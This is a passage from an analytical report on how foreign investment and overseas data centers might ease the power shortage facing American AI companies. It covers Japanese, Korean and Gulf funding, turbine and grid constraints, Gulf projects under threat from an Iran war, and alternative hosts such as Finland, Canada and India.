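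| Investor | Announced | Chosen or committed | Paid | Power running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $550 billion | seven projects, up to $130 billion; 9.2 GW at Portsmouth | $15.4 billion | none; Portsmouth due from 2028 |
| South Korea | $350 billion | Encinal, $22.3 billion and 6.5 GW | – | none; Encinal due from 2029 |
| SoftBank | share of Stargate's $500 billion; 10 GW campus at Portsmouth | $4.2 billion for power lines at Portsmouth | – | none at Portsmouth |
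| Gulf states | about $2.5 trillion | MGX's founding role in Stargate | tens of billions a year for AI | – |

### What the money adds

A foreign investor adds capacity most clearly by building a plant that nobody else would have built by the same date. The best candidate is a fairly small project by JERA, Japan's largest power producer. JERA plans to build a 1 GW gas plant beside a data center in the Midwest for about $3 billion, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Sputnik's *日本捷热能源将斥资30亿美元在美国为数据中心建造燃气发电厂* (2026). The plant should open around 2028 and will supply the data center directly, so it doesn't have to wait for transmission lines. JERA brings both money and experience in building and running power plants. But its partner, a large American technology company, could have hired someone else, so even this capacity may not be extra.

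Foreign investors can also make a project possible by taking on a risk that utilities and lenders refuse, such as building for one huge customer that may fail. The best example is Portsmouth. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy has committed $4.2 billion there for high-voltage lines that the utility AEP will build, according to Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE for 10 GW Data Center*. AEP would have had a hard time justifying such lines for a campus that may never reach its planned size.

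Washington wants Japan to take on much more risk than that. In late 2026 it gave Japan 45 days to pay for small modular reactors (a new type of nuclear plant) and two mineral projects. Japan objected that the governments hadn't agreed who would be liable for a nuclear accident, and it doubted that the mineral projects would make money. But a year earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the fund would favor projects with "virtually no risk," as S&P Global reported. Ordinary lenders will usually finance projects with almost no risk, so a fund limited to them would add very little.

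In other cases, foreign money mostly replaces money from somewhere else. MGX and other UAE funds have discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's latest $30 billion round. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had raised a round four times as large, and the American investment firm BlackRock was also in talks to join the latest one. If the UAE funds withdrew, OpenAI could probably find other investors, perhaps at a lower price. The same seems true of NextEra's gas plants. The company already builds power plants across the United States and could borrow for new ones itself, although cheap Japanese finance may lead it to build more than it otherwise would.

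Foreign money that only replaces other funding would matter more if American investors became less willing to invest. The big technology companies' yearly cash position is expected to worsen by $194 billion by 2027, and a Gulf contribution of $50 billion would cover about a quarter of that. Japan has yet to assign $420 billion of its pledge. Foreign funds are therefore a useful reserve in case financing becomes scarce, although they do little for projects that already have money and are waiting for equipment.

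### What money cannot buy quickly

Outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity to Microsoft, so it could not spend all the money it had planned to and recently cut its 2026 capital budget from $175 billion to $170 billion. Foreign investors face the same delays, and they are competing with very rich buyers. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald.

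Turbines are the clearest example. Portsmouth and Encinal would together have 15.7 GW of capacity. If gas turbines provide two-thirds of that and steam turbines the rest, as is typical of combined-cycle plants, the two projects would need about 10.5 GW of gas turbines. That is 44 percent of the yearly output GE Vernova is aiming for. Unless manufacturers make more turbines, other projects will get fewer.

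For this reason, foreign factories may be worth more than foreign finance. Lutnick said Japanese companies would supply gas turbines, transformers and cooling systems. The Korean agreement goes further, because the United States says it intends to let Korean companies supply turbines to other, similar projects. South Korea's turbine makers are not among the three companies that dominate the market, so their output could increase the supply available to American buyers. Neither government has said how many turbines these companies can deliver before 2030, which would be a better measure of the agreements' value than the dollar totals.

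Getting land and permission also takes time. When AEP announced the Portsmouth project, it was still planning the route of its power lines and had not yet consulted landowners. The lines will have to cross other people's property, even though the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* presents the use of federal land as one of the project's strengths. Encinal has government support, a site and an experienced builder, but most of its capacity may not open until after 2030.

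### What investors want and how Washington screens them

Japan's main reward is lower tariffs, and the financial terms are much less generous. The two countries split a project's profits equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, and then the United States takes 90 percent.

Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a plant that earns $1.5 billion a year after costs. Japan would receive $750 million a year until it recovered its money with 4 percent interest, which would take about 19 years, and then only $150 million a year. If the plant earned just $800 million a year, Japan's half would cover only the interest, and it would never recover the $10 billion. Japan could therefore lose a lot on a poor project without gaining much more from a very successful one, which helps explain why it is resisting some of Washington's choices and why so little of the $550 billion has moved.

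South Korea wants work for its engineering and equipment companies. Gulf investors want a share of AI companies' growth, as well as chips and data centers at home. Epoch AI suggests that some American companies plan Gulf data centers partly to build relationships with investors there. In such a deal, investment in the United States may come with a commitment to build data centers in the Gulf.

American security screening probably delays these investments less than the negotiations do. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign purchase of an American company, and the president can block the purchase on national security grounds. A review takes up to 45 days, an investigation can add 45 more, and the president then has 15 days to decide. Together these stages take up to 105 days, much less than a five-year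 wait for a turbine.

Many power projects avoid this process. CFIUS generally has no authority over an ordinary loan, or over a new plant that a foreign company builds from scratch, because no American business changes hands. Building near a military base can be an exception. Under the Japanese agreement, the American government has picked the projects itself, so it is unlikely to object to them later.

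Screening matters more for Gulf funds that buy into AI companies. A state-owned fund must notify CFIUS before it acquires 25 percent or more of the voting rights in certain sensitive businesses. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that include a board seat or access to technical secrets. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.4 trillion, a $10 billion investment would buy about 0.7 percent of the company, so the UAE funds could avoid most screening problems by accepting shares without special rights. In 2025 President Trump also ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries if they keep their distance from China and other adversaries.

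For a long time, American law also barred foreign companies from owning or controlling a nuclear reactor, but in 2024 Congress relaxed the ban for companies from most wealthy democracies, including Japan and South Korea. These companies can now take a controlling stake if the nuclear regulator approves, although someone must still agree to pay for damage from an accident.

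## Whether data centers abroad can supply the missing power

Data centers abroad will probably meet only a small part of American AI companies' power shortfall this decade. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE have plans for 8 to 10 GW, but by early December 2026 the UAE had only just finished the buildings for the first 200 MW of its largest campus. The war with Iran has made the later stages riskier and more expensive. Finland, Canada and India are nearly as attractive as the United States by one estimate, but a typical project there takes at least as long.

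### Why developers might build abroad

A developer facing a seven-year wait for power in Northern Virginia could look for a country whose government will provide it sooner. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, without the many separate approvals that an American project needs.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, estimates what a 100 MW AI data center would be worth over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion, and each year of delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of that value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, $441 million, so a developer should accept expensive power abroad if it comes a year sooner.

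However, the same paper finds that the UAE is only slightly faster. Ignoring the war, a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 months in the United States. Both figures leave out the search for land and early planning, and include sites that generate their own power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site power, American projects would take about as long as German ones, which take 42 months.

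The better argument for foreign sites is that they add to what the United States can build and provide a backup if American construction slows. If American projects took a year longer, the country would fall from second place in the ranking to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local bans and the power shortage in PJM make such a delay plausible.

Other countries would have to expand their AI computing capacity quickly to make much difference. In 2025 about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States and 14 percent in China, which leaves about 11 percent, or roughly 3 GW, for all other countries. To cover a third of the 28 to 35 GW that American AI needs to reach EPRI's forecast for 2030, these countries would have to add 9 to 12 GW, on top of what their own customers need.

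### What the Gulf states are building

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, announced as a 5 GW site (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Its developer is G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle are among the partners.

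Workers have finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, and G42's subsidiary Khazna is testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to hand over a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman.

The Abu Dhabi buildings took about 19 months to finish after groundbreaking, which is impressive during a war. But the fastest American developers reach a full gigawatt in two years or less, so a country that switches on its first chips quickly can still build much less capacity than the United States.

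Saudi Arabia's main developer is Humain, a state-backed company that aims to have 1.9 GW by 2030. Its biggest project is at Oxagon, part of the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW there. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) identifies the first customer for Humain's Neom campus as Nebius, the company whose New Jersey data center opened late. In October Humain was seeking a builder for a site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

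| Project | Planned | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | first 200 MW built and in testing; rest of the first gigawatt to follow |
| Khazna, Ajman, UAE | 100 MW | built, awaiting handover |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | first 100 MW under construction since about September |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | out to tender in October |
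| Humain and Nvidia | 84 MW | chips due from late 2026 into 2027 |
| Humain and Amazon | 50 MW | due by 2028 |

The last two rows are supply deals, and their chips may go into buildings listed above them. Even counting the whole first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, the projects finished or under construction total about 1.2 GW, roughly the size of one American campus, New Carlisle.

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's October deal with Nvidia will go to an unnamed company in the United States. The deal covers about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), so each chip needs about 3.1 kW. Nvidia's wider partnership with Humain allows for up to 600,000 chips, and the October deal supplies less than 5 percent of that number. At the same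 rate, 600,000 chips would need about 1.9 GW, which is Humain's target. Amazon's contribution is also small so far, at 50 MW, according to Rijo's *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (2026).

Saudi Arabia seems to expect delays with grid connections too. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a state fund agreed in November to lend Humain up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, but only $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW. Starting with the connection makes sense, because it is slow to build and costs little more than 1 percent of the price of a gigawatt site. But the loan also means Humain doesn't yet have a gigawatt of connected power ready for chips.

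### What the war did

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, and fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces.

In March, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and CSIS reports that Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centers, but in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE as well. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

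The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reports that the developer Pure Data Center Group temporarily paused its investment decisions in the region, and a lawyer there said other investors were taking longer to decide. By one estimate, the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million of cover. At that price, fully insuring a $30 billion site would cost $1.5 billion, more than the $1.3 billion a year's electricity might cost.

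The Gulf states also lost much of the income that pays for their AI plans. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait lost an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity, worth about $480 million a day at the pre-war price of $72 a barrel. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still send more than 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid the strait, and they got a higher price for that oil. Qatar was worse off because Iranian strikes stopped its production of liquefied gas. Goldman Sachs projected that a long war could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14 percent, but those of Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have the largest AI plans, by only about 3 and 5 percent.

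Potential hosts in Europe and Asia were also hurt, as gas prices there had risen by about 70 percent by April. American prices were stable because the country's export terminals were already full. Josh You of Epoch AI expected data centers in Europe and Asia to keep running, since electricity is a modest part of their costs. But he thought a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could end some planned projects.

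### Where the conflict stands in December

The war has eased but hasn't ended. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end it, but talks have stalled and both sides are still launching strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American navy is blockading Iran's ports. Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis have repeatedly attacked Saudi oil and transport sites, ABC News reported in November. On November 30 the head of Iran's top security council named American-owned AI data centers in the Gulf as targets, according to Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026).

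Oil exports have recovered more than ship counts suggest. In mid-October, satellite tracking found 0.6 tankers a day in the Strait of Hormuz, compared with 40.4 before the war (Strategic Energy Map, *Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). But many tankers turn off the transponders that make them visible (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026). Estimates of the oil leaving ranged from about 60 to 80 percent of the pre-war level in September and early October.

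By mid-November, the International Energy Agency expected a world oil surplus, partly because Middle East exports were recovering (Reuters, *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover*, 2026). Ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65 percent below normal (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). Gulf governments are regaining their oil income, but data center builders may still have trouble importing materials.

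The UAE is also changing its plans. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first gigawatt should go ahead with extra protection, while the other four will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one attack. The sites could still train a model together, since distances within the UAE are short. But each site would need its own power connection, cooling and defenses, and nobody has published an estimate of the extra cost or delay.

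### Whether the Gulf's plans will survive

CSIS expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington but doubts that they will move their technology investments elsewhere. Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute, is more confident, arguing in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the war hasn't changed the Gulf's main advantages, which are state funds that invest for the long term, cheap energy and a location close to South Asia and East Africa. One American-backed project, a $20 billion partnership between Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, is going ahead.

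The finished buildings in Abu Dhabi support this view. Soliman's comparison with Taiwan, whose chip industry grew despite decades of threats from China, is less convincing. Taiwan's chip factories have few substitutes, but American AI companies can rent data centers in many places. Soliman replies that Gulf funds often pay for construction, so their American partners have less to lose.

Soliman also argues that air defenses can protect data centers, since Gulf states stopped about 93 percent of Iran's missiles and 95 percent of its drones up to May 6. But 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. If ten drones attacked one campus and each had an independent 5 percent chance of reaching it, the chance of at least one getting through would be 40 percent.

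The Carnegie model roughly estimates the financial damage. In a short war, which delays construction by six months and adds 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year for insurance, a site in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a long war, with a one-year delay and 1 percent for insurance, it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place. The first phase in Abu Dhabi seems to have avoided a one-year delay. Later phases look closer to the long-war case, since the conflict is in its tenth month and the quoted price of insurance was well above 1 percent.

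You doubts that the Gulf would have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers, even without the war. The Gulf states produce about 2 percent of the world's economic output and have a small workforce. He also cites Amelia Michael of the research organization GovAI, who observes that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

That seems to contradict Soliman's description of Gulf energy as the cheapest on the planet, but Gulf power is cheap by European standards, though probably not by American ones. The Next Web puts industrial power in the Gulf at around 11 cents a kilowatt-hour before the war, compared with 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe. It also reports that British industrial power costs more than four times as much as American power, so if the British price is no higher than 40 cents, American companies pay less than 10.

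You's doubts are compatible with the more optimistic forecasts. If the Gulf states built all 8 to 10 GW, they would have at most a tenth of the 100 GW or more that EPRI expects worldwide in 2030, and about 3 percent of RAND's highest forecast. Even if the war didn't reduce their plans at all, most of the American shortage could remain.

### Finland, Canada, India and other hosts

If the Gulf stays dangerous, companies may speed up projects in Northern Europe, India or Southeast Asia, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. The table compares some possible hosts, mostly using figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Times run from project approval to first operation.

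| Country | Typical time | Main strengths and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months before the war | state utilities can put AI first; war risk and heat |
| United States | 24 months | many states allow on-site gas; slow grid and local bans |
| Finland | about 2–3 years | cheap power and a cool climate |
| Canada | about 2–3 years | cheap power and a cool climate |
| India | about 2–3 years | cheap construction and labor; slow power lines and land disputes |
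| United Kingdom | 34 months | expensive power; grid waits of about 3 years in Scotland and 5 or more elsewhere |
| Germany | 42 months | one of Europe's most congested grids |

Finland, Canada and India are close competitors to the United States. A one-year delay would reduce an American site's value by 5.5 percent and put it behind sites in all three countries, so the American advantage today must be no more than about 5.5 percent. A good site in Finland could easily be worth more than a poor one in Virginia. Finland's cold weather explains only a small part of its competitiveness, because extra cooling in a hot country costs about $60 million over the life of a $10 billion site.

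India would gain the most from building faster. If its projects took a year less, it would rise from fifth place to second. That would be hard, since power lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes can add years. One company, Colt, took six years to open a 100 MW data center in Mumbai after buying the land.

Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building "AI Gigafactories", but a year later no one had started building one. By comparison, OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December.

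Electricity prices can also stop a project, and they led OpenAI to pause Stargate in Britain. At 40 cents a kilowatt-hour, a data center drawing a gigawatt all year would spend $3.5 billion on power, about a third of what the capacity rents for. The argument that anyone who can afford chips can afford power is much weaker at that price.

### What a foreign site still needs

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and shipments to some countries, including the Gulf states, need a license from the Commerce Department. This gives Washington a lot of bargaining power. To get Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. A host country with power ready may still have to wait for a license, or for chips if Washington changes its policy. A shortage of good chips can hold back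 AI even where electricity is plentiful, as it does in China.

Security is another reason to keep some work in the United States. A data center that runs a model needs a copy of its parameters, and anyone who stole that copy would have the model without paying to train it. A host government can also inspect a data center, regulate it or shut it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI computing could gain influence like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if it could credibly threaten to take that computing offline. Developers could reduce these risks by running only older models abroad, but the newest ones would still need American power.

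Distance is a smaller problem, because users would hardly notice the added delay with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. A message takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the American East Coast. Soliman considers this a major advantage for the Gulf. The advantage is smaller for such chatbots, but Gulf sites could also serve many American users.

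Training across an ocean is harder, because undersea cables have far too little capacity for a run like the 10 GW design. The Gulf's cables also run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, where the war puts them at risk. Foreign sites are better suited to inference, to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, or to complete training runs of their own.

The host country's grid is also a limit. At full size, the UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government can give the campus priority, but it still has to add power plants or take electricity from other users. Building abroad avoids American permits and grid queues, but the shortage of turbines is worldwide.

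### A coalition of allied countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to rely less on Gulf autocracies and to form a coalition with other democracies. Members would approve one another's data center investments faster, cooperate on supplies such as critical minerals, share research on AI security, and agree on common rules for reporting incidents. The aim is to keep most AI computing in democratic countries rather than to speed up AI overall.

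Each member would also have to fix its own delays. The paper recommends quick reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. It also recommends faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their power use, and clean on-site power until data centers are connected to the grid. It advises against subsidies because the industry is already profitable and time matters more than money.

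The domestic reforms would probably do more to increase the power supply than the coalition would. An agreement with Germany wouldn't help an American developer much if the project still took 42 months. Finland and Canada look like better places to start because they already have cheap power and moderate waits. Even there, a project approved in mid-2027 would typically open between mid-2029 and mid-2030, so a coalition formed now couldn't relieve the shortage until the very end of the decade.
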